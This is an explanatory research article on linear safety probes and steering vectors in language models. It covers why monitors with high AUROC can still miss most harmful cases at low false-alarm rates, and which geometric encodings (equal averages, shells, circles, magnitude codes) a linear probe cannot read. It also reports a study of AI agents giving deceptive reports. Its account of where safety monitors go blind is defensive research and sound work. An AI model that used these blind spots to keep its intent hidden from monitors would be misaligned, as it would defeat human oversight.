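# What linear safety probes miss when concepts are encoded by magnitude or curvature

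## What does a linear safety probe measure?

A linear safety probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal state to estimate whether a conversation involves something the developer wants to catch, such as a request for help with violence or a lie by the model itself. Most other monitors use a second language model to read the text of the conversation and judge it. A probe needs no second model because it reuses numbers the first one already computes while answering. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) found that probes were about as accurate as medium-sized language models at spotting conversations where serious harm is possible, while using roughly a millionth of the computation.

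A related tool, the steering vector, changes a model's internal numbers instead of only reading them. Developers can use one to make a model refuse more often. Both tools assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of possible internal states. Researchers have good evidence that this holds for many concepts, but they have also found exceptions, in which a network arranges values along a curve or encodes them by magnitude. They don't yet know whether harmful intent is ever one of these exceptions, or how often probes and steering vectors fail because of it.

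### Activations and scores

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, which is a list of numbers, usually thousands long. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer computes an update from a running total called the residual stream and adds the update to it. Because layers add to this total instead of replacing it, information from early layers can survive into later ones. Researchers can copy the activation at any layer.

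Just as two numbers mark a point on a sheet of paper, four thousand numbers mark a point in a space with four thousand dimensions, and the arithmetic is the same. People call the list of numbers an activation vector because it can also be pictured as an arrow from zero to that point. The arrow's length is the vector's norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers.

A linear probe computes

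score = w·x + b

where x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number that sets the threshold. The dot means: multiply each number in x by its weight and add up the results. A score above zero raises the alarm. The idea is older than safety monitoring. Alain and Bengio used linear classifiers in 2016 to show that features such as the presence of a cat or a dog become easier to extract in the deeper layers of image networks, as Garg, Kleinberg and Peng recount in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026).

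In a toy model whose activations have just two numbers, the prompt "How do I get onto my neighbour's Wi-Fi without them noticing?" produces the activation (4, 2), and "How do I reset my own Wi-Fi password?" produces (1, 3). Subtracting the harmless activation from the harmful one gives w = (3, −1). The harmful prompt then gives 3×4 − 2 = 10 and the harmless one 3×1 − 3 = 0. A threshold halfway between them means b = −5, so the final scores are +5 and −5. A new prompt with activation (3, 1) scores +3, so the probe flags it as harmful.

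Plotted on a graph, this probe is a straight line with harmful prompts on one side and harmless ones on the other. Moving parallel to the line doesn't change the score, so the points (4, 2) and (5, 5) both score +5 even though they are well apart.

With real data, the subtraction takes the average activation over many prompts with the concept, minus the average over many without it. This method is called difference in means. The main alternative is logistic regression. It passes the score through a function σ that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, treats the result as the probability of harm, and adjusts w and b until those probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. In the example, σ(5) is 0.993 and σ(−5) is 0.007. Difference in means uses only the centres of the two groups, while logistic regression also depends on how the points spread around them. Tillman and Mossing (2025),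 in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, describe logistic regression on one layer's activations as the baseline approach. At OpenAI, they trained such probes for harassment and violence on activations from a version of ChatGPT-4o, using 2,610 passages that experts labelled by hand.

The labels come from people or from another model. The probe's score measures how far an activation lies along the direction that separated the labelled examples. If that direction also tracks another difference between the two groups, such as tone or topic, the score includes that difference too.

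A probe scores each token, but a developer wants to classify the whole text, so a rule called the aggregation combines the scores. McKenzie and colleagues tried six rules on layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. Using the last token alone did consistently poorly. The best rules used every token, in either a plain average or a weighted one. Even taking the maximum over tokens is nonlinear, so many "linear" probes contain a nonlinear step. But that step comes after the probe has reduced each activation to a weighted sum, so it cannot restore information lost in that sum.

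### Using the same direction to steer

A steering vector s changes the activation x to x + αs, where α sets the strength. If s is (3, −1) in the two-number example, α = 1 moves the harmless activation from (1, 3) to (4, 2), where the harmful one was, and α = −1 moves the harmful one to (1, 3). The probe's score changes by α(w·s), which is 10 for each unit of α here. Adding a probe's own direction to an activation always raises the probe's score, so the direction that detects a concept is an obvious candidate for producing it.

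A probe's accuracy does not establish whether the model's behaviour follows its score. In *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested two directions for harmful requests in Gemma-2B, a small chat model, on 400 prompts from a benchmark not used in training. The two directions were about equally mediocre as detectors, with 65.2% accuracy for difference in means and 65.7% for logistic regression. The researchers then used each direction to steer the model towards the wrong response for each prompt, meaning compliance with a harmful request or refusal of a harmless one. The wrong response was about 56 times as likely per token as the right one under the difference-in-means vector, and about three times as likely under the logistic-regression vector.

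Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, offer a reason why a vector that detects a concept may not steer it well. A probe's w measures activations, while a steering vector moves them, and the two are interchangeable only if straight-line distance is the right notion of distance between activations. They argue that it is not, because equal distances can correspond to very different changes in the model's output. When they pushed Gemma-3-4B towards third-person verbs by adding the probe vector, the unrelated word "to" also became more probable along the way. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that difference-in-means steering works where a linear readout finds the concept and fails where only a small neural network does, which suggests that the success of steering also depends on how the model encodes the concept.

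### Two ways to grade a probe

A lower threshold catches more harmful cases but raises more false alarms. Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the probe scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) uses AUROC as its main measure because it studies how well activations separate truth from lies overall, and it leaves testing under strict limits on false alarms to future work.

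A deployed monitor needs a threshold, and most prompts in realistic traffic are harmless, as *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) points out. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and a thousand of them are harmful. If 1% of the harmless requests trigger the alarm, the service gets about 10,000 false alarms and at most 1,000 real ones. A second measure is therefore the detection rate at 1% false positives, which is the share of harmful cases the probe catches when the threshold lets 1% of harmless cases trigger the alarm.

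AUROC and the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate can disagree badly. In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful prompts, probe A scores 90 of the harmful prompts above every harmless one and the other ten at the median harmless score. Probe B scores all 100 harmful prompts above 950 of the harmless ones but below the other 50. Both probes have an AUROC of exactly 0.95, because each ranks the harmful prompt higher in 95% of harmful-harmless pairs. But at a threshold that allows ten false alarms (1% of the harmless prompts), probe A catches 90 harmful prompts and probe B catches none.

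Real probes can resemble B. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) recorded AI agents doing everyday tasks in simulated apps, replayed the transcripts through an open model and trained a linear probe to spot false claims in the agents' reports. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 18.9% of the deceptive runs at 1% false positives, 56.8% at 2% and all of them at 5%. A small fraction of honest turns scored higher than most of the deceptive runs. The exact figures call for some caution, because there were only 37 deceptive runs and the false positives count single turns while the detections count whole runs.

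Other monitors with a high AUROC also miss many cases at low false-positive rates. The best probe that McKenzie and colleagues built had an average AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, yet caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at 1% false positives. The best language-model monitor in the same comparison caught 55%, so part of the difficulty is the task itself. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents, combining activations with observable signals, that reached an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% of cases at a threshold certified for 5% false positives. Comparisons between a linear probe and a more flexible one should therefore include both AUROC and the share of cases caught at a fixed false-positive rate, since probes with similar AUROCs can differ widely at the threshold a developer would use.

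### The linear representation hypothesis

Why expect a single direction to capture something like harmful intent in the first place? The usual answer is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode concepts as directions. In the version that Karlekar and colleagues set out, an activation is a fixed offset plus a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by a coefficient for how strongly the concept is present:

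x = offset + c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …

If the directions are nearly perpendicular, then measuring x along v₁ recovers c₁ with little interference from the other concepts, and adding more of v₁ strengthens that one concept. A negative coefficient represents the concept's opposite, if it has one.

Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separated two forms of the claim that networks represent features as directions. A feature, loosely, is any variable the network uses in its computation. The weak form holds that networks represent some or many features this way, and the strong form holds that they represent all or the vast majority. Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, judged the weak form well supported and the strong form "much more speculative". Smith argued that finding directions for many concepts gives little evidence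 about concepts for which nobody has found one, and I think this argument is hard to answer.

The "strong feature hypothesis" of the title adds that each direction has a single meaning a person can understand. If that were also true, a complete catalogue of directions would describe the whole model, and a developer could in principle check each entry for danger. In a later review of the essay, Smith wished it had been more confident and thought the field had since moved away from the strong hypothesis. The weak form is enough for a safety probe, provided that harmful intent is among the concepts it covers.

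The hypothesis also combines two claims, which Chris Olah distinguished in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The first is that features are one-dimensional. The second is that they behave linearly, which means that they combine by addition and that a stronger feature is a scaled-up version of a weaker one. Olah considered the second claim much more important. A feature can behave linearly and still need several dimensions. For example, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) describe circles for days of the week in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, and each circle lies in a flat subspace of the activations. Olah also argued that a linear probe can still find a direction for one fixed property of such a feature, so discovering a curve does not by itself mean that probes will fail.

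A linear probe needs the property to be readable with a weighted sum, and linear storage does not guarantee that. Garg and colleagues treat linear representation and linear accessibility as separate claims. If a network stores m features and only k are active at a time, on the order of k·log(m/k) neurons are enough to store them linearly, provided the decoder can be nonlinear. Because a linear probe does not meet that condition, this result does not guarantee that it can read the features.

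In a magnitude code, size carries information whatever the sign or direction. This differs from a signed amount along one direction, which a linear probe can read. For example, a network might place a request for a bomb recipe twice as far along a harm direction as a request for a cruel prank, and a linear probe would pick up the difference. The vectors (4, 2) and (−4, −2) have the same norm, about 4.5, but the probe from the Wi-Fi example scores them +5 and −15. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found small recurrent networks that do use size this way, keeping several items in the same directions at different scales. They present this as a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis.

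A linear probe gives every activation a score, even when the activation encodes the relevant information in a form that no weighted sum can extract. If a model encoded some or all of a harmful intent this way, what score would the probe give?

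## Which encodings can a linear probe not read?

If the harmful and harmless activations have the same average, a linear probe trained in the usual way gives every prompt the same score. Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved this in *LEACE*, a paper on concept erasure, which means editing activations so that classifiers can no longer find a chosen concept, such as a person's gender. They showed that no linear predictor beats a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if the classes have equal averages.

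A constant guess gives every prompt the same probability of harm regardless of its activation, usually the share of harmful prompts in the training data. If that share is 1%, the score is always about −4.6 and the probe never flags a prompt.

A loss is the penalty that training minimises. In logistic regression, a prompt with score s has a loss of log(1 + e^(−s)) if it is harmful and log(1 + e^s) if it is harmless. Both functions are convex, meaning their graphs curve upwards, so the average loss of two prompts with the same label is at least the loss at their average score. For example, two harmless prompts that score +3 and −3 have losses of 3.05 and 0.05, which average 1.55. If both scored 0, each would have a loss of only 0.69.

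The proof uses the fact that a linear probe's average score over a class equals its score on the class's average activation. Because the loss is also convex, replacing every activation with its class average can't increase the total loss. If the two class averages are equal, this replacement makes every activation the same point, so the probe gives them all the same score. The probe therefore does no better on the original activations than a constant guess.

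The converse also holds. Suppose the averages differ, and start from w = 0 with the best constant b. The slope of the logistic loss with respect to w is then

−p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

where p is the share of harmful prompts and μ₁ and μ₀ are the average harmful and harmless activations. This slope is zero only if the averages are equal. Otherwise, a small step from w = 0 towards μ₁ − μ₀ brings the loss below that of the constant guess. That step points along the difference in means, so both common ways of training a probe fail under the same condition. With equal averages, the difference in means is a list of zeros, which is no use as a probe or as a steering vector.

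### A slab and a shell

In the simplest example, a concept is encoded on a single axis. Half of all prompts contain the concept, and their activations have the value 0 on that axis. The activations for the other prompts have the value +3 or −3, equally often. In a space with many dimensions, the activations with the concept form a flat slab, with the others on both sides of it.

Both averages are 0, so logistic regression sets w to zero and gives every prompt a probability of 50%. All the scores tie, and AUROC counts a tie as half a win, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

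Yet a person who knew the layout could write a more accurate linear rule, such as "the concept is present if the value is below 1.5". This rule correctly classifies every prompt with the concept and the half of the others that sit at +3, so it is 75% accurate. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers convex losses, because accuracy isn't a convex loss. Written as the score 1.5 − x, the rule has an average logistic loss of 1.28, compared with 0.69 for the constant guess, because it gives a high score to every prompt at −3, even though those prompts lack the concept. Logistic regression minimizes this loss, so it favors the constant guess over the more accurate rule.

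The 75% rule would also make a poor monitor. If the concept is harmful intent, the rule flags half the harmless prompts. No linear score does better, because half the harmless prompts always rank above the harmful ones, so the detection rate at 1% false positives is zero. If the two groups were swapped, with harmless prompts at 0 and harmful ones at ±3, the rule "flag anything above 1.5" would catch half the harmful prompts with no false alarms, even though the AUROC would still be 0.5. So equal averages don't rule out a useful linear threshold, but standard training won't find it.

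Squaring the value gives 0 when the concept is present and 9 when it is absent, so any threshold between 0 and 9 separates the two cases perfectly. A quadratic probe can learn this rule. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) treats a linear probe as the first stage of a polynomial. The second stage adds a weighted sum of the products of every pair of numbers in the activation, including each number times itself.

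Because the slab is symmetric, no linear score along its axis ranks examples better than chance. Less symmetric layouts can also have equal averages. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that some linear scores can then still rank examples better than chance, even though a fully trained logistic probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on its own training data. For example, if prompts with the concept are at 0, three quarters of the others are at −1 and one quarter are at +3, both groups average 0. The raw value ranks a prompt with the concept above one without it 75% of the time, but logistic regression still returns a constant.

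The slab example extends to a ball inside a shell. Suppose harmless activations fill a ball of radius 1 around zero, and harmful ones spread evenly over a shell of radius 3. Both averages are at the centre, so a trained linear probe learns nothing. The norm separates the groups perfectly, which makes this a pure magnitude code. Even a linear threshold set by hand soon stops helping as the number of dimensions grows. A flat cut that just misses the ball has a third of the shell on its far side in three dimensions, but less than a thousandth in 100 dimensions.

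Researchers have used nested spheres to test neural networks. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) describes a version in which each point has a norm of either 1.0 or 1.3. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) reports that a network built from squared weighted sums learned to separate the spheres perfectly. In *One Neuron Saved Is One Neuron Earned* (2023), a single quadratic neuron was enough in every dimension tested, while conventional networks with hundreds of neurons still made errors in high dimensions. Small conventional networks are the most common nonlinear probes, so a spherical shell could be present even when such a probe fails to detect it.

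The overall norm doesn't seem to encode the concepts researchers have checked in language models. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compared linear probes on ordinary activations, on activations rescaled to norm 1, and on the norm alone, in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Rescaling reduced accuracy very little, and probes on the norm alone performed close to chance. This test would not rule out concepts encoded by magnitude along only a few directions, since those directions contribute little to the overall norm.

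Averages can also match because the sign of a signal depends on context. Suppose one axis records the topic, with +1 for chemistry and −1 for computer security. On a second axis, harmful requests are at +1 in chemistry but −1 in security, and harmless requests are the other way round. Across both topics, each group averages zero and a linear probe learns nothing. A linear probe trained on either topic alone works perfectly, and multiplying the two values separates harmful from harmless requests in both topics. In models that process images, He and colleagues found a milder version. After they used Belrose and colleagues' method to equalise the averages for X-rays with and without a chest tube, classifiers could still detect the tube among X-rays with the same diagnosis.

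Suppose a probe scores a share h of harmful prompts no differently from harmless ones. Those prompts outrank a random harmless prompt only half the time, so the probe's AUROC can be at most 1 − h/2. If a probe has an AUROC of 0.95, at most 10% of the harmful prompts in its test set can be ones it scores this way. This limit does not apply to kinds of harmful prompt that the test set leaves out.

### Groups that differ in spread

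Usually the averages differ at least a little, and a linear probe picks up something. How much it loses then depends on the shape of the two groups. There is an exact answer if each group follows a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve. Its average μ gives the centre, and its covariance matrix Σ records how far the group spreads in each direction. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, give the best possible score for telling two such groups apart:

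score = xᵀWx + w·x + b

W = −½(Σ₊⁻¹ − Σ₋⁻¹)

w = Σ₊⁻¹μ₊ − Σ₋⁻¹μ₋

The plus sign marks the group with the concept, and the minus sign marks the group without it. The inverse covariance matrix, Σ⁻¹, gives more weight to directions in which a group varies little. The first term, xᵀWx, is a weighted sum of squares and products of the entries of x, and b is the sum of the terms that don't depend on x.

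When the two covariances are equal, W is zero and the score is linear, with w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋). *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) proves that no classifier can beat a linear probe in this case. The best AUROC depends only on the distance between the means, measured in units of the groups' spread. A distance of 1 gives 0.76, 2 gives 0.92 and 3 gives 0.98. If the groups also spread equally in every direction, the difference in means is the best direction for the probe.

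When the covariances differ, the best boundary is curved. Take one axis on which both groups have an average of 0, but the group with the concept has a variance of 1 and the other a variance of 9. With equally many prompts in each group, the formula gives

score = 1.10 − 0.44x²

so the best rule is that the concept is present when x is between about −1.57 and +1.57. This is a blurred version of the slab. The quadratic score has an AUROC of 0.80, and every linear score has 0.5.

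Small differences in variance can add up across many dimensions to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Suppose activations have 4,000 independent numbers, all with an average of 0, and each number's variance is 1 for harmless prompts and 1.1 for harmful ones. A linear probe can't separate the two groups because their averages are the same, and any single squared number is barely better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.52. Adding up all 4,000 squares gives an AUROC of 0.999. This is an extreme case, since real activations are far from independent.

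The type of quadratic probe also matters. A full quadratic probe on 4,096 numbers needs about 17 million weights, too many to train reliably on a typical dataset, so Zhu and Khalili restrict theirs to products of a few weighted sums. The smallest version has 12,289 weights, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe. It could read the slab, where all the information lies along one direction, but would miss nearly all the information in the example with 4,000 numbers.

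### Points on a circle

Curvature hinders a linear probe less than equal averages do. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found that the average activations for the days of the week are arranged around a circle in several language models. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a flat circle, and a probe has to answer a yes-or-no question about the day.

If the seven days of the week lie in order around a circle, a linear probe in the circle's plane can pick out any single day, or the weekend, but it can't pick out Monday, Wednesday and Friday together. The probe separates the days with a straight line, which crosses the circle at most twice, so the days on one side are consecutive. A run of consecutive days can start on any of the seven days and contain one to six of them, which gives 42 ways to label the days yes or no. Adding "all yes" and "all no" makes 44,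 out of 2⁷ = 128 possible labellings.

A linear probe can still partly separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days. The best straight line classifies five of the seven days correctly, and a probe that points from the average of the other four days towards the average of these three has an AUROC of 0.67. The two averages differ for any yes-or-no question about seven evenly spaced days, unless the answer is the same for every day.

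If the twelve months formed a perfect flat circle, evenly spaced, a trained linear probe would learn nothing about which months start a quarter. This is because the average of January, April, July and October would be the centre of the circle, and so would the average of the other eight months. A linear probe could still easily pick out January or the summer.

A quadratic probe's boundary can cross the circle four times, so it can pick out two separate arcs. For seven days, this raises the number of groups of days a probe can pick out from 44 to 114. A quadratic probe still can't pick out Monday, Wednesday and Friday, because they form three separate arcs. That group requires a cubic boundary or a more flexible classifier.

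Curvature also affects distance. A linear probe measures distance in a straight line, so two groups at opposite ends of a circle of radius 1 are 2 apart, even though the route along the curve is 3.14. Hai and Li show that this limits the AUROC of a linear probe for two tight groups on a sphere to about 0.92 if the noise is as large as the radius, and 0.998 if the noise is half as large. In their simulations with noise in every direction, small neural networks did almost no better than a linear probe, and neither did a classifier that knew the exact sphere. A linear probe's worse score on a curved encoding therefore doesn't mean that a nonlinear probe would fix it.

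### What extra dimensions change

A circle uses only two dimensions, and activations have thousands. If the days also differ in other dimensions, a linear probe can answer more questions about them. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) gives a formula for the largest number of labellings that a flat boundary can produce for m points in n dimensions:

2 × [C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, n)]

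Here C(a, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from a set of size a. For seven points in a plane, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 6 + 15) = 44. The number is 84 in three dimensions, 114 in four, 126 in five and 128 in six.

Adding dimensions allows more labellings only if the points spread into them. A flat circle in 4,000-dimensional space still allows only 44 labellings. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) states more generally that the full count applies to points without special alignments, and that other arrangements allow fewer labellings.

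Suppose the circle has a radius of 1 and each day also has a component of 0.1 along an extra axis of its own. A linear probe can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days by giving their axes a weight of +1, the other days' axes −1, and the circle's dimensions 0. The three days then score +0.1 and the others −0.1. The same method works for all 128 labellings of the seven days.

But the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest point, shrinks. A line that picks out Monday on the circle can have a margin of 0.19. With the weights above, the margin is 0.1/√7, or about 0.04, so the second probe could fail under noise that would hardly affect the first.

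Extra dimensions can also make a concept look readable when it isn't. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that linear probes separated all 148 tested concepts perfectly on the training examples, because the activations had many more dimensions than there were examples. With that many dimensions, a probe can fit random labels, so only a test on new examples shows whether it has found the concept.

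A network can itself add a dimension that makes a concept linearly readable. If a later layer computed the square of the value in the slab example and stored it along a new direction, a linear probe at that layer would work perfectly. The last step of a language model is linear, since it scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of the final activation. So if a concept decides between two next tokens, such as the first word of a refusal and the first word of an answer, it must be linearly readable in that activation, whatever form it had earlier. This argument is reassuring about refusals, but it doesn't cover probes on middle layers or intentions that have not yet affected the next token.

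The table below assumes standard training, enough data, and no copy of the same information elsewhere in the activation. It includes the onion code, a way of storing items at different scales that Csordás and colleagues found in recurrent networks. If one item contributes ±1 and another ±0.1 along the same direction, a linear probe reads the first perfectly and the second with an AUROC of 0.75.

| Encoding | What a linear probe picks up | What would read the rest |
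|---|---|---|
| Signed amount along one direction | Everything | Nothing else needed |
| Gaussian groups with different averages and equal covariances | As much as any classifier could | Nothing can |
| Gaussian groups with different averages and different covariances | Part: the difference between the averages | A quadratic probe |
| Gaussian groups with equal averages and different covariances | Nothing | A quadratic probe |
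| Slab: one group in the middle, the other on both sides | Nothing | The square of one weighted sum |
| Ball inside a shell | Nothing | The norm, or a full quadratic probe |
| Signal whose sign depends on context | Nothing across balanced contexts, everything within one | A separate linear probe for each context, or a product of the two values |
| Onion code | The largest item, and part of the smaller ones | A decoder that removes the largest item before reading the next |
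| Flat circle, values in one unbroken arc | Everything, apart from a limit on distance | Often nothing, if noise affects every direction |
| Flat circle, scattered values | Part, or nothing if the values are evenly spaced | A quadratic probe for two arcs, a more flexible one for three or more |
| Circle with extra dimensions that distinguish the values | Everything, with smaller margins | A nonlinear probe, if noise exceeds the margins |

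## Are days and months stored on a circle?

In several language models, the activations for the seven days of the week lie in calendar order around a circle, as do those for the twelve months. Engels and colleagues found these circles with a partly automated search and concluded that models use them for calendar arithmetic. They also saw signs that points between two days stand for times of day. Later experiments showed that very little lies between the days, and that at least one model does its calendar arithmetic by ordinary addition. The circles are also less flat than the usual plots suggest, which makes them easier for a linear probe to read.

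### How the search worked

Two numbers that occur together don't always form a two-dimensional feature. A city's latitude and longitude, for example, could be two separate facts with a direction each. Engels and colleagues wanted a definition that rules out such cases. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that meet either of these conditions:

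- The parts are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude roughly are.
- The parts are never active at the same time, as when each breed of dog has a direction of its own.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation splits it in either way. Points spread evenly around a unit circle are irreducible. If a point's horizontal coordinate is 1, its vertical coordinate must be 0, so the two aren't independent. Rotating the circle doesn't change that. A Gaussian cloud is always reducible, because rotating it to line up the axes with its main directions of spread makes its coordinates independent.

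Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so the researchers used two scores. The separability index measures how much knowing one coordinate reduces uncertainty about the other (their mutual information), at the rotation that makes it smallest. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow straight band. A circle has a high separability index, because no rotation makes its coordinates independent, and a low mixture index, because no narrow band holds most of its points.

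The researchers looked for candidates using sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary, with a penalty for using many at once. Two dictionary vectors could describe a whole circle, but nearly every point would need both, so the penalty favours many vectors spread around the circle, with only a few active for any one point. Neighbouring vectors point in similar directions, so grouping the dictionary by direction should put the whole circle into one group. They rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked at the resulting shapes.

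The researchers sorted about 25,000 dictionary vectors from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, into 1,000 groups. The groups for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combination of the two scores. The researchers also inspected about 2,000 groups from Mistral 7B by hand and found days and months again, but nothing else that was both interesting and clearly irreducible. They could not tell whether such features are rare, whether the method misses them, or whether most of them need more than two dimensions.

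The GPT-2 plots show the second and third principal components, the directions along which the points vary second and third most. The first component tracks what the researchers call intensity, and the circle's radius changes with it. They suggest the full shape is closer to a cone than a circle.

### Swapping one day for another

Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles. They gave the models 49 prompts of the form "Two days from Monday is", covering every combination of seven starting days and seven durations, and 144 similar prompts about months (12 starting months × 12 durations).

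| Model | Days correct, of 49 | Months correct, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Random guessing would get about 7 and 12 right. GPT-2 therefore has the circles but can't do the arithmetic, so arithmetic can't be the only reason the circles exist.

For the two larger models, the researchers edited the activation at the token that names the starting day. They trained two linear probes on its five largest principal components, one for the cosine of the day's angle and one for the sine. To change Monday into Thursday, they set those two values to Thursday's and replaced everything else in the activation with its average over all prompts. They measured how far the model's output moved from the original answer towards the answer for Thursday.

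In early layers, this edit worked almost as well as copying the entire activation from a Thursday prompt. The rest of the activation was the same for every prompt, so later layers could get the starting day from the position on the circle alone. The researchers also tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, and concluded that the angle encodes the day. These edits are good evidence that the model uses the circle to identify the starting day, but they don't show how it then adds the two days.

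### Seven spokes

If days are stored on a circle, the points between Monday and Tuesday might also have meaning. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" shifts it towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues tested whether the days form a continuum and found that they behave more like seven separate states.

Researchers fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days in Llama-3.1-8B, then moved the activation around this curve in equal steps at layer 2, early in the model. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. They also measured how sensitive the activation at layer 28 is to a tiny change at layer 2, and found a local minimum at each of the seven days. For changes along the curve, Llama was 3.7 times as sensitive between days as at them, Mistral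 6.7 times and GPT-2 XL only 1.3 times. In Llama and Mistral, the zones of low sensitivity also stretched inwards and outwards from each day, like the spokes of a wheel.

Wurgaft and colleagues had earlier found that the output changes smoothly along the curve. Gupta and colleagues reproduced this only when they moved the activation at a late layer, where changes pass almost directly into the output.

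The time-of-day test used sentences such as "It was 3pm on Monday", with 22 different clock times. Changing the clock time moved the activation at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all the variation with clock time lay outside the plane of the circle, mostly along an axis at 88 degrees to that plane.

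They also used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day along the circle changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving it the same distance along the direction from "early" to "late" made the prediction 1.1 hours later, and the reverse move made it 1.8 hours earlier. The model therefore encodes time of day, but not as positions between the days on the circle.

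As a sentence becomes less certain about which of two days it means, its activation moves towards the centre of the circle and stays close to one day's spoke. A point between two days therefore does not seem to mean "one or the other". The researchers tested this with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varying how strongly each one favoured the first day. When neither day was favoured, the radius was 21 to 27% smaller than in sentences that named one day firmly, and the angle was no further from the nearest day. In this case the angle encodes which day and the radius encodes how definite it is, so part of the information is in a magnitude.

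Finally, they collected 49,678 short web excerpts that end in the name of a day. The activations for each day were scattered so widely that they appeared to fill the gaps between days. The researchers then replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions. The scatter fell from 0.65 of the circle's radius to 0.23, leaving seven distinct clusters. The surrounding text mostly shifts all seven days together and hardly rotates the circle.

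The sensitivity result needs some caution because it assumes that models are least sensitive around activations they normally produce, which earlier studies support but haven't settled. Part of the pattern also comes from the output scores for the names of days, although the pattern remained when the researchers removed those scores. The results on clock times and web text are stronger evidence because they don't depend on the assumption about sensitivity. Separate states are also unsurprising for days, since there are only seven of them, and colours could turn out differently.

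### Adding first, wrapping round later

A model could answer "What month is six months after August?" by moving halfway around the circle from the point for August. It could also treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the second method.

Their main evidence comes from copying parts of activations between prompts. When they copied the relevant part from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, it answered 14, or occasionally 114. In tests of this second kind, the model gave the predicted number over 60% of the time and never gave a month.

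On a circle of twelve months, 9 and 21 would be the same point, because both mean September. The copied activations still produced two different numbers, so the model hadn't yet reduced 21 to 9. In many of the month questions that Llama got wrong, it had computed the right sum but failed to convert it to a month.

The addition happens at layer 18, at the last token of the question. The researchers traced it to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in that part of the layer. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. The researchers found the circle at the token naming the starting month or day, but couldn't reliably find one for the answer until layers 22 to 25, after the model had done the sum.

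This finding fits with the swapping experiments, because Engels and colleagues edited the token for the starting day. Later layers can get the starting day from the circle even if the circle plays no part in the addition. But the finding weakens Engels and colleagues' broader claim that the circle is the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. Feucht and colleagues tested only questions that count forwards, and they studied only one model, so other models may work differently.

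### Where the circles come from

The circles probably come from the text that models train on. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. January appears near February more often than near August, and the same pattern holds starting from any other month.

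A table of these frequencies has a special form, in which each row is the row above it moved along by one place. The strongest patterns in any such table are sine and cosine waves. Simple word-embedding models, which give each word a list of numbers based only on which words appear together, learn the strongest patterns in the table. If month m has the angle θ = 2πm/12, with January as 0, its list is proportional to

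(a₁cos θ, a₁sin θ, a₂cos 2θ, a₂sin 2θ, a₃cos 3θ, …)

The sizes a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on get smaller. The first two numbers trace a circle, and the rest add ripples in further dimensions. The researchers proved this for word embeddings and found similar shapes in large language models.

The circle remained even when the researchers deleted all co-occurrences between months from the statistics. Many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are seasonal and carry enough information about the time of year to recover the order of the months.

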